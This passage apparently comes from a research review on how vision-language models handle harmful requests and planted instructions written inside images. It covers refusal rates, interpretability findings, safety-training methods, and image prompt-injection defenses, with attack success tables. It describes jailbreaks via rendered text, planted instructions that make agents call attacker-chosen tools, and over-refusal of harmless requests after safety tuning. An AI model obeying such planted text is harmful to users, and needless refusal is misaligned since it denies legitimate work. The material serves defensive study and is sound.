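| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 11.7 |

The models refused about 10 to 60% of the time when the image was paired with an unrelated question, and about 61 to 100% of the time when it was paired with the neutral template. Li and colleagues count refusals of unrelated questions as mistakes, because if a user asks for a bread recipe and the attached image contains a harmful request, the right response is the recipe. The lower range therefore doesn't mean that the models were less safe. Without an image, the models refused at most 6.1% of the unrelated questions.

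The words in the image are the same in both cases, but answering the request they contain is the model's task only with the neutral template. An ideal model would score 100% with the template and 0% with the unrelated question. Qwen3.5-9B comes close, with a difference of 89 points, so it must be able to read the words and use the question to decide whether they matter. Qwen3-VL 2B's difference is only 12 points, which suggests that it often reacts to harmful words whether or not the question is about them.

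*DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs every harmful or harmless instruction in its images with a request to describe the image. A model can describe a harmful instruction accurately without carrying it out, so a reply that isn't a refusal may still be safe.

The average refusal rate is only about 5 points higher in the typed column than in the neutral-template column, and for Gemma-4 it is lower. Choosing requests that models refuse when typed raises the typed rate and so tends to widen the gap. But these requests are also clear-cut, and the gap could be larger for borderline ones.

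### The effect of attaching any image

A typed request and its rendered version differ both in where the words appear and in whether the input includes an image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the image by attaching the same blank one to 100 typed prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The blank image also lowered attack success on harmful prompts by 5 to 18 points. On some open models, adding an image reduced refusals.

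A typed request with a blank image attached separates the two effects:

$$G = (R_{\text{typed}} - R_{\text{typed+blank}}) + (R_{\text{typed+blank}} - R_{\text{image}})$$

For Qwen3-VL 2B in the table above, the 13.3-point gap is the sum of −10.0 from attaching an image and 23.3 from moving the words into the image. Attaching an image makes this model more cautious, which offsets almost half of the effect of moving the words. For GLM-4.1V, the 17.5-point gap is 7.4 plus 10.1, so over 40% of it appears even when the request stays typed. The second term is an imperfect measure of the effect of moving the words, because the neutral template also adds a typed question.

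### Reading ability

In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) used a program of the same name to move the key harmful words of a typed prompt into an image, leaving the rest typed. They tested two LLaVA-1.6 and two VILA-1.5 models on prompts about cyberattacks, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, with harmless questions as a control. All four models understood nearly every harmless question when it was typed, but noticeably fewer when the key words were in an image. With the key words in an image, the models also refused fewer harmful prompts, even among those they understood. The drop in refusals was especially large for medical prompts.

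Refusals can fall by more than harmful answers rise, because the model misunderstands some requests instead of refusing or answering them. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful typed requests and answers 20. When the key words are in images, it misunderstands 40, refuses 30 and answers 30. Refusals have fallen by 50, but harmful answers have risen by only 10. Poor reading doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because the model refuses only 50% of the 60 requests it understood, compared with 80% of the typed requests.

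Downer and colleagues suggest that poor alignment between the models' image and text vectors causes the remaining failures, but they didn't test this. In their comparison, the wording sometimes changed along with the format, because another language model first shortened prompts of over 200 characters. They expected leading commercial models to read the images better but didn't test any.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, moved the whole instruction into the image. On three open models, this raised attack success by an average of 11.6 points over typed requests. It also succeeded more often than putting only the key phrase in an image.

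If models gave harmful answers mostly because they misread text in images, models that read better should give fewer. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Seeing the Threat* that built-in text recognition substantially strengthens resistance, because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 accurately read text that LLaVA-1.5 couldn't transcribe. But their own results on FigStep's requests, which are rendered as images, are mixed.

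| Model | Refused | Partly refused | Answered | Failed to engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 52 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18 | 22 | 60 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20 | 30 | 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10 | 2 | 4 | 84 |

InternVL2.5 fits the argument, but Qwen2.5-VL reads text just as well and answered more requests than LLaVA-1.5. The paper concedes in its conclusion that models with built-in text recognition remain vulnerable. LLaVA-1.5 may also understand more text than it can transcribe. When the team matched the model's image vectors to the nearest words in its vocabulary, some matches were fragments of the text in the image. Every percentage is a multiple of 2, which suggests the team tested each model on only 50 images.

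Llama 3.2 Vision answered the fewest requests because it seldom engaged with them, often declining by saying that it couldn't identify people, even when the image contained none. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the instruction, while other judges might count it as a refusal. This difference could explain why they found 86% of its replies to MM-SafetyBench off task, whereas in *MMAligner* the same model refused 49% of requests from that benchmark and seldom went off topic.

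A model can also seem safe because it can't read the text in an image. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "safety-by-failure". The models PALO and PARROT gave unsafe replies to as many as 35% and 39% of harmful requests written in English in images. When the requests were in other languages, the models often invented a scene or produced incoherent text. Their low rate of harmful answers in those languages would probably rise if their reading improved but their refusals didn't.

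### Do the safety features still respond?

Li and colleagues searched each VLM's language model for neurons that cause refusals. They first selected neurons whose activity differed between harmful typed requests that the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then set each candidate's activity to its average on harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. Other neurons can take over when one stops contributing, so the team disabled the neurons it had found and repeated the search, for up to three rounds.

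A search using harmful typed requests found 48 to 130 neurons per model linked to refusals, about 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests similar to those used in the search and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling these had no consistent effect on refusals of new pictures. But disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average, so refusals of pictures depend partly on the features that respond to typed requests.

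This doesn't settle how the models process rendered requests, because the picture search used mostly photographs. The ablation results for the neutral template likewise cover harmful pictures but not images of text. In some models, the neurons may also control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, disabling them removed stock refusal phrases much more often than it changed GPT-4o's verdict.

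In *MMAligner*, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether refusals learned from text still work when an image is present. For each of four open models, they computed the direction from the average internal vector of harmless typed requests to that of refused ones. An input's position along this direction is

$$s(x) = \left(\mathbf{e}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}\right)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

where **e**(x) is the input's internal vector, **μ** is the average for harmless inputs of the same kind, and **d̂** is the direction scaled to length 1. To find the refusal boundary, the team pushed the vectors of 20 harmless inputs along **d̂** until the model refused, and took the median distance.

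Pushing the vectors of 50 harmless inputs with images by that distance made the models refuse 68 to 92% of them. Pushing the vectors equally far in the opposite direction or at a right angle produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. The models could therefore still refuse inputs with images, but harmful ones often fell short of the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful typed requests crossed it, compared with 42.6% of those with images.

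When the open models didn't refuse, 83 to 98% of their replies at least partly addressed the harmful request, so poor understanding doesn't explain most of these failures. This is strong evidence that the safety features respond too weakly to requests split between a picture and typed text, but the evidence is less direct for requests written entirely in an image.

### Training on images

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave the clearest early sign that training on images could weaken refusals. It compared two VLMs built on the same language model, Llama 2. MiniGPT-4's developers had left the language model's weights unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2's had fine-tuned them. MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of prompts shown as screenshots, and mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5%. Poorer understanding of images probably doesn't explain mPLUG-Owl2's lower refusal rate, because it identified risks in pictures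 with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for MiniGPT-4.

The two models differ in more than whether their developers fine-tuned the language model, so the comparison can't prove that fine-tuning was the cause. The weakened-refusal explanation also predicts that mPLUG-Owl2 had become more willing to answer typed requests, and the comparison doesn't show whether it had. A low refusal rate on typed requests wouldn't be enough to show this, because the original language model may also have refused few of them. LLaVA-NeXT refused only 30.4% of typed requests in *MMAligner*, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to weak safety training in the language model it was built on.

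### Which explanation fits which models

Unresponsive safety features best explain the failures of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads text in images well, refuses most typed requests and gives relevant answers to harmful requests with images. Poor reading explains some of the missing refusals in LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, but these models also refused less often when they understood the prompts. Weakened refusal is the most likely explanation for mPLUG-Owl2. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL 32B show almost no gap between typed text and images of text on clear-cut requests, so there is little to explain unless borderline requests give a different result.

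When part of the request was moved into an image, refusal rates fell by 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The cause is still unknown, and outside researchers can't inspect these models' internal vectors. But researchers could present each request as typed text, as typed text with a blank image, and as an image of text, and separately ask the model to transcribe the image. If the model transcribes the request correctly but answers it only when it is shown as an image, poor reading can't be the cause.

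With open models, researchers could also give the typed requests to the language model as it was before image training. If it refuses many more of them than the finished VLM does, image training has probably weakened refusal. To check whether images of text depend on the same safety features as typed text, they could disable Li and colleagues' text neurons and repeat the test with rendered requests and the neutral template.

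## Training models to refuse requests written in images

A provider can train a VLM to make the same decision about a request whether it is typed or written in an image. The decision should match for harmless requests, such as the pupil's exercise sheet, as well as for harmful ones.

### Scoring typed and rendered pairs

To measure this, a researcher presents each of N requests twice, once typed and once as an image of the same words. Let tᵢ be 1 if the model refuses the typed version of request i, and vᵢ be 1 if it refuses the rendered version. Each is 0 otherwise. Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same decision:

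$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-|t_i-v_i|\right)$$

A model scores 100% if it refuses every request or answers every request, so the researcher also has to record which requests deserve a refusal. A hypothetical test could contain 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

| Request | Typed version | Rendered version | Pairs | Outcome for the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused | Refused | 40 | Correct refusal |
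| Harmful | Refused | Answered | 8 | Missed refusal |
| Harmful | Answered | Answered | 2 | Missed refusal |
| Harmless | Answered | Answered | 43 | Correct answer |
| Harmless | Answered | Refused | 6 | Over-refusal |
| Harmless | Refused | Refused | 1 | Over-refusal |

The model makes the same decision in 86 of the 100 pairs, so consistency is 86%, although in three of those pairs it is wrong both times. On the images, it fails to refuse 10 of the 50 harmful requests (20%) and refuses 7 of the 50 harmless ones (14%). Refusal totals alone would hide much of this, because the model refuses 49 typed requests and 47 rendered ones but changes its decision on 14.

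### VLGuard and supervised tuning

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, an early safety training set for VLMs. It has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, with instructions and answers that GPT-4V wrote. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, one that the model should follow and one that it should refuse, so the model can't decide whether to refuse from the image alone. Training on these roughly 3,000 examples makes the model more likely to give the written answer, whether that is help or a refusal.

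LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 90.4% of FigStep's rendered requests before tuning and none afterward. Tuning on a text-only safety dataset stopped the model from answering plain typed harmful requests, but it still answered 87.0% of FigStep's images. Examples for supervised tuning apparently need to include images.

Zong and colleagues also found that training on safety examples alone made the model refuse too much. They tested this with XSTest, a set of typed questions that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. The last column below gives the average score on general tests with images. All figures are percentages.

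| Training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Unsafe XSTest questions answered | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 61.5 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions, which its general score did not reflect. Adding ordinary examples to the training data eliminated most of these refusals. But the XSTest questions were typed, so they can't show whether the model achieved its perfect result on FigStep by recognizing harmful requests or by refusing requests because they were written in images.

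VLGuard tuning has worked less well on some newer models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it made InternVL2-8B overdefensive and less helpful, while LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to the harmless examples, which came from LLaVA's own training data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites results by Rong and colleagues that show a much larger effect. On MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests with sensitive-looking pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of requests before tuning and 95.0% after VLGuard tuning. After tuning on Think-in-Safety, a dataset that also teaches the model to reason about safety, the rate was 64.0%. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of everyday dangers, also found that models tuned on VLGuard often gave a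 stock refusal.

### Preferences and rewards

Supervised tuning gives the model one reply to copy. Preference training gives it two replies to the same input and marks one as better. A common version, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the input, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. The model being trained assigns probabilities π, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns π₀. The factor β scales the difference, and the logistic function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, compared with the original.

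For a harmful request written in an image, the preferred response y⁺ would be a refusal. For a photographed exercise sheet, y⁺ would be the worked answer and the rejected response y⁻ would be a refusal, so the training directly penalizes needless refusals. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) supplies preference data for images and evaluates tuned versions of three VLMs on both unsafe requests and harmless MOSSBench items. Its unsafe tests include MM-SafetyBench, which mixes images of text with other pictures, so the overall MM-SafetyBench score doesn't separately measure performance on requests written entirely in an image.

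Reinforcement learning can replace the pairs with a score for each reply. SafeGRPO, one of the methods that *DailySafe* (2026) applies to Qwen3-VL-8B, uses fixed rules to reward the model's safety reasoning and its final answer. If those rules reward only refusals, they encourage the model to refuse harmless requests too, as a dataset with no harmless examples would.

### Unlearning harmful answers

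Unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text, so several teams have tried to get protection from text alone. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain answers. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, use the loss

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_h,y_h) + L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_h,y_r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta;\,x_n)$$

L_CE, the cross-entropy, is high when the model gives a reply a low probability. Because the first term has a minus sign, training lowers the probability of the harmful answer y_h to request x_h. The second term raises the probability of a fixed refusal y_r. The third keeps the model's output on harmless inputs x_n close to that of a frozen copy.

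*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) reported that unlearning on text, which changed only the language model, also protected VLMs against harmful requests that used images. The range of harms in the data mattered much more than whether the data included images. Balaji and colleagues found the same at first. Text unlearning cut the share of FigStep's requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse from 85.6% to 0.9%.

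That contrasts sharply with the 87.0% that remained after supervised tuning on text. One likely reason is that unlearning makes the harmful answer itself improbable, whether the request is typed or written in an image. Another likely reason is the difference in harmless training data. Zong and colleagues mixed in examples from LLaVA's visual training, while Balaji and colleagues used 617 typed questions, which do little to keep the model answering images. Balaji and colleagues also used typed prompts to check general ability in this experiment.

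The three models trained with unlearning succeeded on FigStep, but they failed to refuse 58 to 69% of a new set of images that presented harmful requests in 11 different ways. Success on FigStep was therefore a poor predictor of how they would handle other requests rendered as images. The failures also mean that the models hadn't just learned to refuse every image.

CrossInf, the team's remedy, still uses text for unlearning but changes only part of the language model. It divides the model into blocks, such as one set of attention weights in one layer. For each block, it estimates how strongly an update on harmful text would affect the model's behavior on a small sample of harmful images. It then applies unlearning to the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the rest. CrossInf uses the images only to choose the blocks, not to train the model.

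The share of blocks to change is a setting that strongly affects the results. The table gives the percentage of the varied images that each model failed to refuse. The third column uses the setting that did best on these same images, and the last column uses the one the team used in its other tests.

| Model | Text unlearning | CrossInf, best setting | CrossInf, setting from other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
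| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 62.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 13.5 | 63.5 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 3.8 | 22.1 |

The last column is the fairer estimate because a provider has to choose the setting before an attack, and in that column InstructBLIP does worse than with plain unlearning. The results look better when Llama Guard 4 classifies the replies, since it flags none as unsafe for any model at either CrossInf setting. However, in a sample of replies labeled by three people, it missed 74% of the unsafe replies from unlearned models. Counting refusal phrases instead overstates attack success, because a garbled, useless reply counts as a successful attack.

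Unlearning from images carries over to typed requests even less reliably. LLaVA-1.5 stopped answering almost all the image attacks it was trained on but still failed to refuse 40.3% of typed requests about the same topics. A provider who tests only the form of request used in training would miss these failures.

### REGAP and the distance between image and word vectors

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that, across a handful of open models, a larger distance between image and word vectors went with more harmful answers (correlation 0.71). Their method, REGAP, reduces the distance during pretraining, when only the projection layer between the image encoder and the language model is learning:

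$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf{f}^{v}_{a}-\mathbf{f}^{t}_{b}\rVert^2$$

L_pre is the usual loss for predicting a picture's caption. The second term averages the squared distances between the picture's m projected vectors and the caption's n word vectors, and α scales it to about the same size as the first term.

For any image vector, the average squared distance to the words equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. For example, if the only words were at 0 and 4 on a line, an image vector at 10 would have an average squared distance of 68, and one at the midpoint, 2, would have the minimum, 4. The new term therefore pulls all of an image's vectors toward the mean, while the caption loss keeps them different enough to describe the image. Neither term contains information about harm, so REGAP relies on the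 language model to refuse harmful requests once the vectors look more like text.

The team tested REGAP on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, first without and then with it. MiniGPT-4 is missing because it couldn't follow the instructions in two of these tests.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, harmful prompts with web pictures | 68.3, 52.0 | 47.2, 36.4 |
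| MM-SafetyBench, images of text | 30.4, 25.9 | 26.6, 24.7 |
| FigStep | 59.0, 58.8 | 46.9, 35.1 |

The gains are larger for typed requests with a picture attached than for most requests written in images. LLaVA's FigStep score hardly changed, although the underlying language model gave unsafe answers to only 0.5% of those requests when they were typed. Yang and colleagues lowered the score further, to 44.0%, by combining REGAP with an image encoder trained to resist small pixel changes.

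REGAP adds about 5% to training time. It also lowered LLaVA's score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 58.2 to 55.6. Both drawbacks are small, but REGAP gave LLaVA almost no protection against FigStep.

### Steering with a refusal direction learned from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) introduced MARS in June. MARS adjusts the language model's internal vectors in one layer while the model is running, without changing any weights. The paper computed the refusal direction **d̂** from typed requests, the same way *MMAligner* did.

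Used directly, this direction was a poor guide for images. In some models, attaching any picture moved the internal vector toward refusal. MARS corrects for this by subtracting **μ**, the average vector for 128 images of random colors:

$$\mathbf{h}_c = \mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \max\!\left(0,\ \mathbf{h}_c\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}\right)\hat{\mathbf{d}}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \frac{r}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert+\epsilon}\,\mathbf{s}$$

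The corrected vector **h**_c points toward refusal if its product with **d̂** is positive. Otherwise, **s** is zero and MARS does nothing. The radius r is the distance from **h**_c to the nearer of two centers, one for answered text and one for refused text. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

Dividing by the length of **s** makes the push about r long, even when an input leans only slightly toward refusal. Suppose the centers lie at (−3, 0) and (5, 0), and **d̂** is (1, 0). An input at (0.1, 3) moves to about (4.4, 3), while one at (−0.1, 3) does not move. A harmless form that falls slightly on the refusal side of zero can therefore get nearly as strong a push as an obvious attack.

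The team tested five models. The table gives percentages, first without MARS and then with it. The first two columns show how often the models refused to caption harmless and unsafe pictures. HADES combines harmful pictures with words, and MMMU is the collection of college-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Harmless pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused | HADES refused | MMMU accuracy |
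|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1, 1.3 | 18.2, 43.3 | 17.9, 59.2 | 39.8, 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1, 7.3 | 0.2, 68.1 | 17.2, 95.8 | 50.1, 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5, 10.3 | 11.2, 70.4 | 16.7, 88.3 | 51.3, 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1, 2.2 | 14.2, 78.5 | 62.0, 98.3 | 50.8, 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1, 0.6 | 22.9, 51.1 | 65.3, 99.5 | 50.8, 38.2 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the increase in refusals ranged from 9 points for Gemma 3 to 42 points for Molmo2. Neither benchmark has separate results for requests that consist entirely of rendered text.

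D'Incà and colleagues measured refusals by counting stock refusal phrases, a method that can count unsafe replies as refusals. By that count, InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of HADES requests, but Llama Guard, their second measure, rated only 79.8% of its replies safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe.

Without the correction for images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures. But **μ** is computed from colored rectangles, so it captures only how attaching an image shifts the vector, and an image full of writing may shift it differently. A developer could instead compute **μ** from harmless documents and check whether the model refuses fewer ordinary forms.

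Qwen3.5 refused almost no harmless pictures when asked to caption them, but it lost a quarter of its MMMU score, which the team attributes to over-refusal. Exam questions with diagrams are much closer to homework than captioning is, so this result is a reason to check for over-refusal on homework.

### Outside tests of commercial models

Shayegani and colleagues measured how often commercial models refuse questions in which a harmless photograph becomes harmful when combined with the typed words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% of these, and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused fewer than 60%. When the team asked for a point or box on the picture instead of a written answer, the rates fell to 74.1% and 7.7%. Whether these models refuse can therefore depend on the form of the output as well as the input, which is a concern for robots and browser agents that act on such coordinates.

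The same team's training experiments support the lesson from VLGuard that safety examples must take the same form as the requests the model will need to refuse. When the safety examples were all ordinary questions, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 1.8% of this benchmark's harmful requests for a location, down from 9.7% before training. When the examples also included requests for a location, it refused 96.5%.

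### Keeping forms, signs and homework answerable

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in images can learn to refuse any image of text. If 95 of every 100 images of text in a safety dataset contain harmful requests, this rule is right 95% of the time, which leaves little error for training to correct. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same rule is right only half the time. The harmless images need the same lettering and layout as the harmful ones, or the model can use appearance to tell them apart. They should also include harmless requests that use alarming words, as XSTest does for typed questions.

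The answers to the harmless examples matter too. Shayegani and colleagues took theirs from the model they were about to train, keeping only correct answers that weren't refusals. This technique, self-distillation, teaches the model to refuse without teaching it a new way to answer other requests. On harmless requests from the two areas they trained on, over-refusal stayed at or below 5.3%. On MOSSBench, which they hadn't trained on, it rose from 15.3% to 24.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and it reached 55.0% when they left out the safety examples in ordinary question form. Harmless examples evidently prevent over-refusal best on requests that resemble them.

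Writing in an image may be especially likely to trigger refusals. When Li and colleagues attached a harmful picture to harmless typed questions, nine of their ten models refused fewer than 26% of the questions, whereas harmful text in the image had raised the rate to as much as 60%. But because that text was harmful, the result doesn't show that models distrust text as such. Repeating the test with harmless text in the same lettering would show whether they do.

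For some images, a model should do the harmless part of the task and warn about the rest, instead of refusing outright or answering without a warning. *DUAL-Bench* calls this a safe completion and would count it as the ideal reply if a user asked for a translation of a notice in which one line gives dangerous advice.

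## Treating text in images as data and not as instructions

An assistant should treat words in an image as if the user had typed them when they are the user's own request rendered as an image, but not when they are instructions embedded in material the user has shared. Someone who uploads a receipt and asks for the total wants the assistant to read every line and perhaps quote some of them. But the assistant should not treat any line as a new task, even a harmless one.

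Researchers describe text in images as data, not instructions. An instruction changes what the assistant is trying to do, while data changes only what it believes, which may then affect how it carries out the user's task. Suppose the user wants a reminder to return a pair of shoes, and the receipt in the image allows 14 days for returns. The assistant should set the reminder within those 14 days, because the user's request makes the deadline relevant. If the receipt also includes a request for the user's contacts, the assistant can mention the request but shouldn't send the contacts.

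A command detector such as MPIDetector can't tell from the wording alone whether to treat text in an image as data or as instructions, because that also depends on what the user asked for.

### Forms, guides and warning signs

The words "Sign here" on a form are a command addressed to the person filling it in. If the user asks what the form requires, the assistant should mention the signature. If the user asks the assistant to fill in the form, the request clearly covers the name and address, but less clearly the signature, since signing could commit the user to a contract. The assistant should leave that line blank and ask.

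A user can also ask the assistant to follow the instructions on a page, such as a guide to setting up a printer. The assistant can't do this if it treats every step as mere information. The request therefore gives the page some authority, but only for steps that serve the user's purpose. The assistant should install the printer's driver, for example, but not upload the user's saved passwords. Many steps are less clear-cut, and an attacker can choose ones that look routine. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that ordinary-looking page requests compromised defended web agents in about 92% of adaptive tests.

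An assistant would be making a serious mistake if it ignored a sign reading "Danger: high voltage", even though the sign has no authority to give it instructions. The user presumably wants to stay unharmed, and the sign is evidence about how to do that. A robot should stop, and smart glasses should warn the wearer, which they can't do if a filter like TaCo-Guard has blurred the sign as a suspected attack.

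The sign could also be fake. Stopping for a false warning usually just wastes time, but walking on because of a false "safe path" sign could cause an injury. A developer could therefore let unverified text make an assistant more cautious, but require other evidence before the text makes it less cautious. This rule doesn't protect against attackers who want the robot to stop.

### Warnings and transcripts on frontier models

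*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven simple defenses on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received an ordinary question about a document image that contained a planted instruction. The attack succeeded if the model called a tool (a function that acts outside the conversation) with exactly the details the attacker wanted. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

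| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt to treat image text as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt to call only tools the user asked for | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Image shrunk to half size and enlarged again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Filtered OCR | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered OCR and a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Full OCR text between warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

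In the last three defenses, GPT-5-mini transcribes the image, and the main model receives the transcript along with the original image. Two of these defenses use a filtered transcript, which omits anything GPT-5-mini recognizes as a planted instruction. Filtering alone barely helps GPT-5.5, presumably because the instruction is still in the image. Adding a warning not to follow instructions that appear only in the image lowers the rate further on all three models.

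The final version keeps the whole transcript, including the planted instruction, and adds a notice before and after it saying that the transcript is untrusted data. On GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this works better than either filtered version. Labeling the transcript may therefore matter more than filtering it, but the experiment can't confirm this because the versions also differ in the wording and number of their warnings.

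No defense achieves a low attack success rate on all three models. Shrinking and enlarging the image works best on GPT-5.5 but leaves the rate for Gemini at 57%. The prompt about tools cuts the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 47% to 8%, but for GPT-5.5 by only one percentage point. A developer who switches models would have to test the defense again.

These results probably overstate how well the defenses work, because Chen and colleagues tuned the attacks against the undefended models and did not re-tune them to any defense. They also report only attack success, so the defenses' effect on ordinary reading is unknown, though a lower resolution presumably makes small print harder to read. However, they delivered each image in the user's message, and they expect the attack to work less well when the image arrives as tool output, since models are trained to give tool output less weight than the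 user's words. They didn't test this.

### Pictionary turns untrusted text into images

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) presents Pictionary, a defense that puts untrusted text into images. When an agent fetches an email or a web page as text, Pictionary draws the words in black on a white background, without filtering or rewriting them, and gives the model the picture instead. The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions stay as text.

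The defense relies on a modality gap, in which models favor typed instructions over conflicting ones in images. Zhang and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting harmless instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one typed and the other in an image. The models nearly always followed an instruction that came alone, whether it was typed or in an image. When two conflicted, they followed the typed one between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image. The researchers think this is because developers mostly use typed examples to teach models to follow instructions, and train them to treat images as things to describe.

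The evaluation covers ten models and two test suites. In DirectInject, the user asks about a document that contains a planted instruction. This suite has 56 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging, and the evaluation uses 130 such combinations in this suite. A combination counts as compromised if any of seven fixed attacks succeeds.

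In a further, adaptive test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two automated attackers and seven human experts searched for stronger attacks, including ones aimed at images. The experts spent 144 hours on the search. The team counted a case as compromised if any of the pooled attacks worked. All figures below are percentages, given first for typed text and then for rendered text.

| Model | DirectInject attacks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo user tasks completed under attack | Adaptive attacks |
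|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 90.4, 90.2 | 14.3, 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9, 0.0 | 1.5, 0.8 | 70.5, 62.2 | 97.6, 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.0 | 92.7, 92.6 | 19.0, 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0, 0.0 | 29.2, 7.7 | 71.4, 64.9 | 83.3, 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3, 0.0 | 14.6, 0.0 | 50.3, 43.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4, 58.9 | 60.8, 22.3 | 88.8, 90.2 | not tested |
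| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4, 7.1 | 50.8, 12.3 | 84.7, 84.4 | 77.8, 40.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0, 64.3 | 32.3, 23.8 | 87.1, 72.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2, 55.4 | 83.1, 41.5 | 77.7, 87.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0, 46.4 | 90.0, 49.2 | 63.8, 52.0 | 100.0, 97.8 |

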